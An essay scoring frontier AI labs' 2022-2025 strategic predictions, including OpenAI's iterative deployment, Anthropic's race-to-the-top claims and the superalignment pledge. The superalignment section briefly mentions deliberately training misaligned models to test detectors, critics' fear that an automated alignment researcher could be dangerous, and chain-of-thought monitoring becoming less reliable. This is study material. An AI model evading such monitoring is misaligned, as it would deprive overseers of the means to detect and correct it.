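# How frontier AI labs' strategic predictions fared, 2022 to 2025

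## What did the labs predict their strategies would achieve?

A frontier lab is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models that are among the most capable of their time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all competed to build such models between 2022 and 2025. Their leaders wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Several of them also warned that AGI could cause a catastrophe. They justified building it anyway with forecasts about how the technology would develop and how rivals, governments and the public would react.

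DeepMind is the oldest of the five labs. Demis Hassabis co-founded it in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014 for about $500 million, TIME reported. Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and left its board in 2018, Reuters reported (Sriram, Mehta and colleagues, 2023). Sam Altman runs OpenAI, and Microsoft is a major investor. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, where they had led the work on GPT-3, an influential text-generating model, and Dario Amodei became Anthropic's chief executive. Meta, which owns Facebook, was already a social media company when it built its Llama models. Musk launched xAI in July 2023.

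On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot that answers questions and carries out requests in ordinary written language. It was built on a large language model, a program that learns from vast amounts of text to predict which words come next. OpenAI (2022) reported in its launch post that it had turned this model into an assistant by having human trainers write sample conversations and rank alternative answers, then training the model further towards the kind of answer they ranked highly. The underlying model had finished training early in 2022, so much of what was new in November was public access. The company warned that ChatGPT sometimes wrote "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers".

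Few people at OpenAI expected ChatGPT to become so popular so quickly. Staff who ran a betting pool on the number of first-week users guessed 100,000 at most, according to an account that Willison (2023) quotes. The company's president, Greg Brockman, announced a million users within five days. He told Forbes that "None of us were that enamored by it" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Google and DeepMind had similar systems that they had not released for testing. Hassabis told the Swiss newspaper NZZ, "I didn't expect this program to go so viral" (*DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis*).

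Most of the labs' forecasts came after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. The labs made the earlier ones without knowing how the public would respond to such a system.

### Why build the thing you fear?

A theory of change is an organisation's account of how its actions will lead to the outcome it wants. A charity that hands out mosquito nets expects families to hang them over beds, which should prevent bites and so reduce malaria. If families use the nets for fishing instead, the plan fails, however good the nets are. An AI lab's theory of change starts with training a powerful model and ends with the world coming through the arrival of AGI in good shape. Most of the steps in between depend on what competitors, legislators and users do, rather than on the lab.

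The labs usually started from the premise that somebody would build AGI regardless. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, OpenAI's February 2023 strategy text, Altman denied that it is "possible or desirable for society to stop its development forever". Anyone who accepted this premise had to either stand aside or try to influence how AGI was built, and the labs chose to try to influence it.

That premise alone does not explain why a worried company would build at full speed. The blogger Scott Alexander tried to fill in the missing steps in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023), though he had not asked OpenAI and offered his account as guesswork. Suppose a careful lab is two years ahead of the careless ones. It can use that lead only once, by slowing down while the others catch up. If it slows down now, researchers get two more years with weak models, learning how to stop a chatbot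 from saying bad words, whereas if it waits until just before dangerous systems arrive, they get two more years with models that resemble the dangerous ones. On this reasoning, the careful lab should race now and slow down later. A second argument is that at some point an AI will do something frightening enough to make governments and scientists act, and it would be better for that to happen five years before the truly dangerous systems than five months before.

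Alexander doubted all of this. The plan works only if the careful lab gets a lead and keeps it, slows down when doing so costs the most money, and governments respond sensibly to the scare. Meanwhile, every advance brings the dangerous systems closer. On Metaculus, a forecasting site, the expected date for superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability) had moved from about 2043 to 2031 within a year or so. That would leave researchers eight years to learn how to control such a system, instead of the twenty they had counted on. Alexander suspected that the forecasters had overreacted, but the worry did not depend on the exact year.

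### OpenAI's case for gradual release

OpenAI called its approach iterative deployment. It would release successively stronger models to the public so that OpenAI and society could learn from each one before the next. The launch post for ChatGPT already used the phrase and presented ChatGPT as "the latest step" in that programme. Altman gave a much fuller defence in his text three months later.

In the central forecast, Altman wrote that a gradual transition would give people and institutions time to understand what was happening, adapt the economy, and "put regulation in place". He expected people to encounter weak versions first and find out what goes wrong "while the stakes are relatively low". He recommended that developers use "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration", because nobody could plan for AGI in a vacuum and the world should avoid having only "one shot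 to get it right". These forecasts concern different groups, and either could learn without the other, as when a company learns a great deal from its users' complaints but a legislature learns nothing.

Alexander noticed that Altman named no waiting period between releases. A plan that relies on adaptation would have OpenAI wait until society had adjusted to each model, and researchers had learned what they could from it, before releasing the next. At the time, ChatGPT was three months old, OpenAI had already helped Microsoft launch a chatbot for its Bing search engine, and Alexander expected GPT-4 within months.

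Altman did give a reason for wanting AGI early, though a counterintuitive one. Timelines to AGI could be short or long, and the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it, could be slow or fast. Altman wrote that many at OpenAI thought the safest of the four combinations was "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds". He argued that short timelines seemed easier to coordinate around and more likely to lead to a slow takeoff, partly because there would be less unused computing power available for a sudden jump (the "compute overhang" argument). A slow takeoff would in turn give researchers time to solve the safety problem by experiment.

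Altman also forecast OpenAI's own behaviour. He wrote that the company was "becoming increasingly cautious with the creation and deployment of our models" as its systems came closer to AGI, and that its decisions would require "more caution than many users would like". OpenAI would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefits and harms shifted, for instance because releases were "accelerating an unsafe race". The company's Charter, an older statement of principles, makes a stronger promise that OpenAI would stop competing with a safety-conscious project with compatible values, and start helping it, if that project came close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Alexander welcomed the clause and asked who would judge the odds and decide which projects qualified.

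One of Altman's forecasts is in tension with the others. Even if the transition began slowly, OpenAI expected it "to happen pretty quickly in the final stages", since an AGI might speed up its own development. Gradual exposure would help least at that point, because institutions that need years to adapt would not have them. Altman's answer was that AGI developers would probably need to coordinate "to slow down at critical junctures", which would depend heavily on how well the competitors were getting along by then.

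### Anthropic's case for a safety lab at the frontier

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety*, published on 8 March 2023, starts from scaling laws, the finding that language models improve in a regular way as developers make them larger and train them on more data with more computing power. Anthropic therefore considered rapid progress "a predictable consequence of the exponential increase in computation". In a footnote, it attributed most of the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3 to a roughly 250-fold increase in computation, and guessed that another 50-fold increase separated GPT-3 from the best models of 2023. It expected "around a 1000x increase" over the next five years, or roughly fourfold a year.

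If the scaling laws held, the resulting jump in ability would be much larger than the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and many of Anthropic's staff felt that it could bring human-level performance across most tasks. The company was willing to defend a more modest estimate, a better than 10% chance of broadly human-level AI within a decade. It also wrote that large models differ from small ones in kind, through "sudden, unpredictable changes", so its forecast covered the general level of ability but not when any particular skill would appear.

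Anthropic warned that rapid progress "may trigger competitive races" in which companies or nations deploy untrustworthy systems. This was a fairly mild prediction, since Anthropic hedged it with "may" and ChatGPT had already been out for three months. It was also awkward for Anthropic, which planned to work at the frontier itself.

Anthropic said it worked at the frontier because safety research needs frontier models, and a lab far behind would be studying the wrong systems. It argued that some of the most serious problems might only arise in systems near human level. Some safety methods also work only on large models, including Constitutional AI, in which a model critiques and revises its own answers against written principles. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, proving it will require a large model. The company admitted that this reasoning was in tension with its wish to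 avoid a situation in which safety research "accelerates the deployment of dangerous technologies".

As a compromise, Anthropic left most of its capabilities research unpublished, because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It had also held back its first Claude model in 2022. Amodei later attributed that delay partly to doubts about whether to "kick off a race", in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*. These statements of intent contain a forecast that a company can train frontier models without speeding up everybody else.

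Anthropic expected the results of its research to depend on how hard safety turned out to be, and it declined to guess how hard that was. If existing techniques were nearly enough, the company's work would make little difference. If the problem was hard but soluble, Anthropic would find safe ways to train powerful systems and spread those methods. If it was close to insoluble, the company would gather the evidence and "sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions could work to prevent dangerous AI. Like the alarm argument that Alexander attributed to OpenAI, this last plan would work only if somebody heeded the warning.

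The idea of a "race to the top", Anthropic's term for competition in which one lab's safety practices push rivals to match them, entered the public debate a few months later. In July 2023, Amodei told the US Senate that the company's safety measures were "an important step forward in a race to the top on safety", according to the *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing discussing AI*.

Anthropic (2023) put its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) into effect on 19 September 2023, with commitments aimed at catastrophic risks, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The policy required Anthropic to pause training more powerful models if its models outgrew its safety procedures. Such a rule gives a company a commercial incentive to solve the safety problem, because it can't move forward until it does. In the announcement, Anthropic hoped that adoption "as a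 standard across frontier labs" might spread this incentive to the whole industry.

That hope requires rivals to adopt such a policy and the policy to bind them once they have it. In November 2023, an Anthropic employee who introduced *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit* extended the idea to governments, describing a race to the top in which "both companies and countries build off each others' ideas".

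### DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Hassabis had argued for restraint earlier, in the 15 March 2022 episode of *DeepMind: The Podcast*. He thought that AGI might come within a decade or two, and that progress would be "more incremental" until a threshold was crossed. Before that threshold, he expected a grey zone in which AI systems would start to feel strange, perhaps by producing an original scientific theory that held up. At that point, he said, the best course "might be to pause the pushing of the performance of these systems" so that the world's best scientists and mathematicians could analyse them in minute detail and maybe prove their limits. He had raised this with the mathematician Terence Tao as a problem more pressing than pure mathematics. OpenAI also promised to take more care later on, but Altman proposed to learn about systems by releasing them, while Hassabis proposed to pause and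 study them.

Hassabis repeated the warning in an interview that Perrigo, in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (2025), dates to November 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT's release. "I would advocate not moving fast and breaking things", Hassabis said. TIME published the remark in January 2023, after the release, in *DeepMind's CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He's Urging Caution* (2023).

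TIME wrote that Hassabis wanted DeepMind to be a standard bearer that led by example, an idea similar to Anthropic's later race to the top. The profile also includes an early sign of how competition could weaken caution. DeepMind's ethics board had discussed whether to publish Chinchilla, research on how to get more capability out of the same computing power. The lab published it partly because, in Hassabis's words, "we weren't the only people to know". At an event in October 2023, during the chatbot boom, Hassabis was still asking the industry to "use the scientific method", according to Public Policy Forum's *Demis Hassabis on AI at 'a pivotal moment in human history'* (2023).

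In July 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made a different case in an open letter, "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward". Meta released its Llama models with open weights, meaning that anyone could download the trained models and run or alter them. Zuckerberg argued that this would stop a few companies from holding all the power, that outside scrutiny would make the models safer, and that large institutions with plenty of computing power could keep smaller bad actors in check. He also argued that closing models would not keep the technology from hostile states, because they could steal it. A year later he was less sure, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*.

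Musk started xAI as a reaction to ChatGPT. *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft* (Metz and McBride, 2023) reported its formation on 12 July 2023 and its mission to "understand the true nature of the universe". In March of that year, Musk had signed a call for a six-month pause on some AI development. Sriram and colleagues wrote that xAI's safety plan was to build a "maximally curious" AI instead of programming morality into it. Musk reasoned that such a system would favour people because "humanity is just much more interesting than not-humanity". He expected superintelligence in five or six years, around 2028 or 2029. It is hard to see how anyone could test the claim about curiosity without building the system.

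Kyle Kosic, an xAI engineer formerly of OpenAI, made a more testable argument at the company's first public discussion, where he said that "the biggest danger of AI is monopolization by a couple of entities". McBride and Metz (2023), in *Elon Musk asks why there's no 'massive evidence of aliens'*, quote both this remark and Musk's statement that xAI was "definitely in competition" with OpenAI.

The labs disagreed about the effects of competition. Anthropic worried that competitors would lower each other's standards, while Kosic and Zuckerberg worried that there would be too few competitors. Altman partly agreed with both sides, expecting wide access to decentralise power but fearing an unsafe race.

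### Eight claims

Without the hopes and the hedges, the labs' reasoning comes down to eight claims on which later events have a bearing.

| No. | Claim | Who made it, and when | Before or after ChatGPT's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gradual release gives society time to adapt and governments time to regulate | OpenAI, February 2023 | After |
| 2 | Developers and society learn from each release how to handle the next | OpenAI, November 2022; OpenAI, February 2023 | Same day; after |
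| 3 | Reaching AGI sooner makes for a slower takeoff and easier coordination, though the last stages may go fast | Altman for OpenAI, February 2023 | After |
| 4 | Labs will act with more caution as AGI comes nearer | Hassabis in *DeepMind: The Podcast*, March 2022; OpenAI, February 2023 | Before; after |
| 5 | More computing power will keep bringing predictable gains in general capability | Anthropic, March 2023 | After |
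| 6 | Rapid progress may trigger competitive races | Anthropic, March 2023 | After |
| 7 | A safety-focused lab at the frontier can lead its rivals to match its practices | Amodei, July 2023; Anthropic, September 2023 | After |
| 8 | Wide access and more developers make AI safer than control by a few companies | Kosic of xAI, July 2023; Zuckerberg of Meta, July 2024 | After |

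## How can a strategic prediction be scored fairly?

Most of the eight claims are too vague to mark simply right or wrong. Altman expected gradual release to give people time to "put regulation in place", but he did not say which governments would act, what they would require or by when. An admirer of OpenAI could count the first AI law anywhere as a success, while a critic could insist on a world treaty. A fair score needs rules that both would have accepted before they knew the outcome.

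### Five steps to a verdict

The scorer first quotes the claim with its date, because a forecast made in early 2022 took more foresight than the same forecast a year later. The scorer then writes down what would have counted as a hit or a miss. For Altman's claim, a reasonable hit would be binding rules on the strongest models, in force before those models could do great damage. It would be a miss if models reached that point while governments had only voluntary promises to rely on. Finally, the scorer looks up what happened, asks what would have happened anyway, and gives one of five verdicts.

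| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Borne out | The outcome came about, and the evidence supports the cause if the claim names one |
| Partly borne out | The outcome came about only in some places or to some degree, or mainly for another reason |
| Not borne out | The time for the outcome came and the outcome did not |
| Not yet tested | The deadline or the necessary conditions have not arrived |
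| Too vague to score | No possible outcome would have counted as a miss |

Forecasts that give a probability are harder to score. If broadly human-level AI doesn't exist by 2033, Anthropic's estimate of a better than 10% chance could still have been right, since an event with a 10% chance usually doesn't happen. It takes many forecasts to show whether events that a forecaster calls 10% likely happen about 10% of the time, and the labs made only a few that included probabilities.

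A strategy can also be right in one respect and wrong in another. Altman forecast that governments would regulate, proposed that this would happen because people would meet weak systems first and learn from them, and assumed that the result would be good. But governments might pass laws for an unrelated reason, or pass them because of ChatGPT without making anyone safer. The verdict covers the forecast and its mechanism. Whether the outcome was good needs a separate judgement, because people who agree on the facts can still disagree about its value. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, for example, called ChatGPT's release a "Rorschach test" for the field.

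### What would have happened anyway?

A lab that takes credit for an outcome implies that the outcome would have been different without the lab. Nobody can observe that alternative, so the evidence has to be indirect. Timing is often the most useful evidence. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT was released, so ChatGPT can't be the reason the EU set out to regulate AI, though it may have changed what went into the law. Comparisons help too. If a rival adopted a safety policy soon after Anthropic did, it matters whether the rival was already drafting one and whether governments were asking for it. Decision-makers' accounts of their own motives are weaker evidence, since people tend to remember the flattering reasons.

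The labs' shared premise, that somebody would build AGI regardless, is the hardest to check in this way. Each lab is one of the competitors the others have in mind, so predicting a race can help cause one. For example, in *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the company steers its research towards AI that improves itself because this is "the only way to remain at the frontier of AI research". He also stressed that he was not recommending a great acceleration as the right choice for researchers collectively. A competitor could sincerely hold both views too, and then both companies would speed up. The prediction of a race would come true, but that would be poor evidence of either company's foresight.

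### Ways to get the score wrong

A plan that the lab controls can be judged only by whether the lab followed it, not scored as a forecast. Anthropic, for example, decided to leave most of its capabilities research unpublished. The only forecast involved was its hope that this would avoid speeding up its rivals. Often a single sentence mixes the two. When Pachocki wrote "I expect and hope for voluntary slowdowns to become commonplace", he made a prediction about the industry, expressed a wish, and talked about something his own employer could help bring about.

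A vague claim cannot be proved wrong. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, told an Edge (2015) class that well-known pundits make dramatic statements without "specifying the conditions, or a time frame, or likelihood". Anthropic's warning that rapid progress "may trigger competitive races" is nearly impossible to prove wrong, because a decade without such races would not have contradicted it. A claim with a date can also be hard to score. In 1949 the novelist Robert Heinlein wrote that space travel would come in much less than fifty years. Holden Karnofsky (2022), in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, discussed a scoring exercise that marked this prediction as incorrect, and a reader objected. Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth twelve years after the prediction, so the score depends on whether one man in orbit counts as space travel.

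In hindsight, people who make more predictions have an advantage. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, for example, has made so many that admirers can always point to hits. Dan Luu, a programmer who has examined futurists' records, quotes a widely repeated tally of 147 predictions, of which 115 were correct and another 12 "essentially correct", for a success rate of 86%. Outside assessors were less generous. They consistently found that slightly more than a tenth of the predictions they marked were impossible to decide, and *Assessing Kurzweil* rated him an acceptable forecaster with "very poor self-assessment". This is a reason to be careful whenever forecasters mark their own work, as Anthropic later did with its scaling policy. The economist Tyler Cowen, whom Karnofsky quotes, warned against studying only the thinkers who became famous for getting big things right. The same warning applies to picking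 out only a lab's best predictions. A fairer method is to settle the list of claims before looking up the outcomes, and to leave the embarrassing ones on it.

Finally, a claim can come true for reasons its author didn't give. Anthropic forecast in 2023 that more computing power would keep making models more capable. Part of the later progress came from reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Pachocki sees such advances as "discoveries along the path of scaling". On that view, Anthropic was also right about the cause. Someone who thinks the new training method mattered more than the extra computing power would give Anthropic full credit for the forecast but only half credit for the explanation.

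### A worked example: the superalignment pledge

In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023), Ilya Sutskever, the company's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, announced a new research team. Alignment means getting an AI system to do what people intend. The existing method relied on humans to judge a model's answers, and they expected it to fail once a model's work became too complex for humans to judge. They wanted to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and run it on a vast scale so it could work out how to align systems more intelligent than itself.

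To check whether such a researcher could be trusted, the team would use AI assistants to help people evaluate work they could not evaluate alone. It would also search automatically for bad behaviour and for warning signs inside the model. Finally, it would deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether its tests could detect them.

The pledge had an input of computing power ("20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years"), an outcome ("solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment") and a deadline of four years, which means July 2027.

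**The input** was up to OpenAI, so it can be scored by whether the company kept its promise. A few weeks after the announcement, Leike told Rob Wiblin, of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, that the promise was for a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had at the time plus what it had on order, and that it was for the problem, "not necessarily for this particular team". The amount was fixed, and Wiblin raised the concern that it might end up small compared with OpenAI's total computing power in later years.

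The team lasted ten months. Sutskever left in May 2024 and Leike resigned days later. On 17 May OpenAI confirmed that the team no longer existed separately and said it was integrating the group more deeply across its research (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist's Exit*, 2024). The company said this change had begun "weeks ago" (Axios, *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands*, 2024), so it may have started before the two leaders left. Gizmodo (2024), citing Wired, reported that co-founder John Schulman was the new head of the research.

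Four days later, Jeremy Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team never got anywhere near that share, according to half a dozen people familiar with its work. It received a much smaller allocation in the quarterly budget, and managers routinely turned down its requests for extra chips between budgets. One person said nobody had ever told the team how to count the 20%, so it could have meant 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and the rest in the fourth.

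Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to his requests for comment. But Leike had already written publicly that "sometimes we were struggling for compute", which fits their account. The sources disagreed about when the compute shortage began. Five said it worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman and Altman returned, which cost the team its most powerful advocate. Another said the shortage had been there from the start. If the five are right, a boardroom fight helped break a promise that OpenAI might otherwise have kept.

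In a U.S. Senate (2024) letter of 22 July, Brian Schatz and four other senators asked Altman whether OpenAI would honour the pledge and, if not, what share it was spending. The company answered that it would. On 1 August, in a post that NDTV reproduced, Altman described the commitment as at least 20% for "safety efforts across the entire company". That is broader than the 2023 promise. In the original announcement, OpenAI expected many teams to help align superintelligence, but it listed work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT as additional. If that work counts towards the 20%, the promise is much easier to keep.

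OpenAI did not keep the promise as the team understood it. On the most literal reading, the company has until July 2027 to use a fifth of the compute it had secured in 2023. That is probably a modest amount by 2026 standards, and outsiders would struggle to check whether the company uses it as promised.

The outcome is easier to score because OpenAI defined success in a footnote to the announcement. The definition included providing evidence and arguments that "convince the machine learning and safety community" that the problem is solved. The company also wrote that it was optimistic but "not guaranteed to succeed", so this was a goal with a hopeful forecast.

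Nobody has met that test, and the real progress made so far falls well short of what OpenAI set out to achieve. Pachocki wrote in September 2026 that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Leike titled a January 2026 post *Alignment is not solved*, though he added that the problem increasingly looks solvable. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that more capable models have also become better aligned on several measures, but not by enough to match the higher stakes.

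The deadline has not passed, so the formal verdict on the outcome is "not yet tested". However, Leike set earlier milestones in a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*. By mid-2025, he wanted a set of techniques that would give the team confidence in an automated alignment researcher, so that most of the remaining work would be engineering. He said the researcher itself should be mostly finished by mid-2026, "assuming the capabilities are there".

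OpenAI appears to have missed both. In September 2026 Pachocki still listed building an automated AI researcher, and working with it on alignment, among the company's goals. He also reported that one of its main safety checks, reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, was becoming less reliable. Leike had allowed for delay if models turned out too weak to help with research, but that explanation is hard to defend when, in Pachocki's words, they can "carry out research projects". Leike had also told Filan that if the team missed its goal, "we have to tell the public", but the team no longer exists.

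It is unclear whether the full fifth would have made a difference. One of Kahn's sources said that the shortage blocked the team's more ambitious ideas, although the team published experiments in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one. Leike moved to Anthropic and continued his alignment work there, and *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which began as an internal Anthropic document, takes a similar view of how much is left to do. This is only weak evidence that computing power was not the sole obstacle, because nobody has shown what a lab could achieve by giving a fifth of its computing power to the problem. OpenAI kept its strategy of using AI to align AI after the team ended, and has described the strategy as "not yet proven".

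### The same rule for critics

Critics of the labs also made predictions, and fair scoring requires dates and mechanisms from them as well as from Altman. In July 2023 the entrepreneur Liron Shapira responded to the superalignment announcement in *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*, urging OpenAI to stop. That is a recommendation, not a prediction, so the superalignment team's collapse does not make it true. A critic can be scored only after saying what will go wrong if the company carries on, and by when.

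Filan put a more specific objection to Leike. Critics of the plan had argued that an AI good enough to do alignment research would have to be creative, able to plan and expert in how AI systems go wrong, and that such a system might already be dangerous. Leike replied that this was an empirical question. He thought the work could be split into small, self-contained tasks, so the system would not need long-term goals of its own.

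The team's fate does not settle that argument, because the team ran short of chips and lost its leaders before it had built anything like the automated researcher it planned. A critic may have predicted failure on the grounds that such a researcher would be too dangerous to use. If July 2027 passes without a solution, that critic will have been right about the outcome but will still need separate evidence for the reason.

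## Did ChatGPT's release speed up the race between labs?

Anthropic's warning that rapid progress "may trigger competitive races" is too vague to be proven wrong, but the narrower question of whether ChatGPT sped up the race can be answered. Racing means developing or releasing models faster, or with less care, because a rival might get there first. If ChatGPT sped up the race, companies must have done things after 30 November 2022 that they would otherwise have done later or not at all. Google clearly did. The evidence is weaker for money and computing power, because much of the growth that people credit to ChatGPT had started before its release.

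### Ten weeks from ChatGPT to Bing

Google earned most of its revenue from advertising, and a chatbot that answers a question in full gives people little reason to click on ads. In December 2022, Grant and Metz reported in the New York Times that ChatGPT had led Google's management to declare a "code red". According to a memo and an audio recording obtained by the newspaper, the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had upended the work of numerous groups to meet the threat. Google also reassigned people from research, Trust and Safety (the department that deals with abuse and harm) and other teams to help develop and release new AI products in the months before a conference in May.

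Google had announced its own chatbot, LaMDA, in 2021 but had not released it, although Grant and Metz thought it could rival ChatGPT. Employees asked at a company meeting whether Google had missed an opportunity. Pichai and Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, replied that Google had similar technology but that moving too quickly would be a "reputational risk" for a company so much larger than OpenAI, according to Wikipedia's *Bard (chatbot)*. In January 2023 Google told employees to speed up work on a competitor anyway. The reputational risk had presumably not changed, but Google could now also see what it might lose by waiting.

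On 23 January Microsoft (2023) announced a "multiyear, multibillion dollar investment" in OpenAI, which press reports put at $10 billion. On 6 February Pichai introduced Bard in Google's *An important next step on our AI journey*. Bard ran on a small version of LaMDA, and at first only "trusted testers" could use it. The next day Microsoft unveiled a new version of its Bing search engine, which used an OpenAI model "more powerful than ChatGPT".

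At the Bing launch, Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella said that "a race starts today" (Michigan Public, 2023). Bing had slightly over 3% of the search market and Google about 93%, so Microsoft had little to lose from a race. Speaking of Google, Nadella told The Verge, "I want people to know that we made them dance" (Bove, 2023, *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he hopes Google is ready to compete*). The same week, Google's chatbot Bard made a factual error in a promotional video, and the stock market value of Google's parent company fell by more than $100 billion.

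Bard and GPT-4 both reached the public in March 2023. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, later described the competition as "a race to the bottom". GPT-4 is weak evidence that ChatGPT sped up the race, because OpenAI was already planning an early 2023 release before anyone outside the company had used ChatGPT. Bard is much stronger evidence, because Google had kept the model behind it, LaMDA, to itself for well over a year, then announced Bard 68 days after ChatGPT came out.

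### What had started before ChatGPT

Accounts of the race often include Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI among the effects of ChatGPT's release. For example, a Quartz article for the chatbot's third anniversary (2025) listed the investment between Google's "code red" and the rush to release Bard.

Nadella was already worrying about Microsoft's investment in OpenAI in April 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. As Microsoft prepared to invest the $10 billion, he wrote in an internal email that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. (IBM had relied on Microsoft's software for its personal computers, and Microsoft later outgrew it.) The email came out in May 2026 in the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman and Microsoft, GeekWire reported. Nadella testified that the investment was a "one-way door" because Microsoft could not afford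 to build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for itself.

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reportedly in advanced talks to raise funding from Microsoft* (2022) summarised press reports that the two companies were in "advanced talks" by October 2022. They aimed to close the deal by the end of that year, according to documents for other investors described in Semafor's *Microsoft eyes $10 billion bet on ChatGPT* (2023). ChatGPT may have improved OpenAI's terms, but Microsoft was well on the way to making this investment before the product's public release. Its investments in OpenAI were already growing, from $1 billion in 2019 to $2 billion in 2021, according to Quartz (2026).

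OpenAI's valuation rose much faster after January 2023. A share sale in 2021 had implied a value of nearly $20 billion, SiliconANGLE reported, and the January 2023 deal that Semafor described put it at $29 billion, a rise of less than half over at least a year. By spring 2026 the company was worth $852 billion, according to PBS, about 29 times as much as in January 2023. OpenAI is only one company, and its valuation also reflects three years of better models, so it isn't a reliable measure of AI investment as a whole.

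On 3 February 2023, the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose described a "feeding frenzy of investors" in an article that *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!* (Picciano, 2023) reproduced in full. ChatGPT had more than 30 million users by then. Anthropic was reportedly in talks to raise $300 million, and the share price of the media company BuzzFeed more than doubled when it announced a deal to use OpenAI's technology.

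No such speed-up is visible in training compute, the computing power used to build a model. Google said in its Bard announcement that the largest AI computations were doubling every six months, or growing fourfold a year. That figure describes models from before ChatGPT could have had any effect. Some of Anthropic's founders had noticed even faster growth, tenfold a year, in the mid-2010s. In March 2023, three months into the boom, Anthropic's forecast also came to fourfold a year, so the lab expected growth to continue at about the same rate as before ChatGPT.

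A forecast does not measure what happened, and a steady growth rate in training compute can hide an effect of ChatGPT's release. At fourfold annual growth, each year's largest models need about four times as much computing as the previous year's. That growth might have slowed without the money that ChatGPT attracted to pay for it.

The gaps between OpenAI's numbered models are also a poor measure of whether development sped up. GPT-3 came out in 2020, GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, so the wait hardly shrank, but this count leaves out the company's first reasoning models, which it released in late 2024 and which mattered more than many numbered releases. ChatGPT did shorten the time between finishing a system and releasing it, but it is much less clear whether it also shortened the time needed to build one.

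### How long does a lead last?

In Alexander's reconstruction of the case for racing, a careful lab could build up a lead of perhaps two years and use it for safety work at the end. The Chinese start-up DeepSeek gave the labs a reason to doubt this in January 2025, when it released its reasoning model R1 only months after OpenAI's first models of that kind. Quartz's anniversary article said DeepSeek had matched OpenAI's performance at a fraction of the cost. DeepSeek said its model cost under $6 million to train, which Quartz said might be an understatement. Shares in the chipmaker Nvidia still plummeted on the news, and investors asked whether American companies had been spending too much on the wrong approach.

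OpenAI suffered further setbacks later in 2025. When GPT-5 disappointed its first users in August, OpenAI's odds of having the best model fell from 75% to 14% on prediction markets within an hour. In November, Google's Gemini 3 received rave reviews, and Altman told his staff to expect "rough vibes". A Google researcher had warned of something like this in a memo that leaked in May 2023, writing, "We have no moat, and neither does OpenAI".

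AI companies found it harder to win customers than to match a rival's model. Anthropic launched Claude a few months after ChatGPT and then spent about three years catching up with OpenAI, according to a Reuters investigation of June 2026 that Inside Retail republished. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users by November 2025. Being first with a popular product gave a company an advantage that outlasted its technical lead, which probably explains why the companies kept racing even though those leads lasted only months.

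This is a problem for the plan that Alexander described, though, because a large customer base does not give a lab two spare years for safety research if a rival can match its best model within a few months.

### The chatbot that Anthropic kept back

In the summer of 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, Anthropic had roughly 50 employees and a new chatbot far more powerful than anything Amodei had seen, according to Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic*. (Reuters dates the training of the first Claude to early 2022.) Amodei held the chatbot back, partly for fear of starting a race. On a podcast in February 2026, he called the decision "very commercially expensive" and estimated that "probably the world gained a few months", according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026).

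OpenAI and Anthropic offer the best natural comparison from this period. Both had chatbots at about the same time, but OpenAI released its chatbot while Anthropic waited. In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, read Anthropic's delay as a costly signal. Any company can promise to be careful, so governments and rivals have little reason to believe such a promise. They have more reason to believe it if the company would lose something by breaking it.

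Imbrie, Daniels and Toner distinguish four kinds of costly signal. A company can tie its hands with a public commitment, or sink money at the start into something such as a testing facility. It can also take on installment costs, which fall due later, or reducible costs, which it pays up front but may earn back. Anthropic's delay looks most like an installment cost, because the company kept losing potential customers who had already settled on ChatGPT. They argued that by waiting until another company had a comparable product on the market, Anthropic had shown its willingness to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have set off. Toner sat on OpenAI's board at the time, so this was unusually public criticism of a company she helped to oversee.

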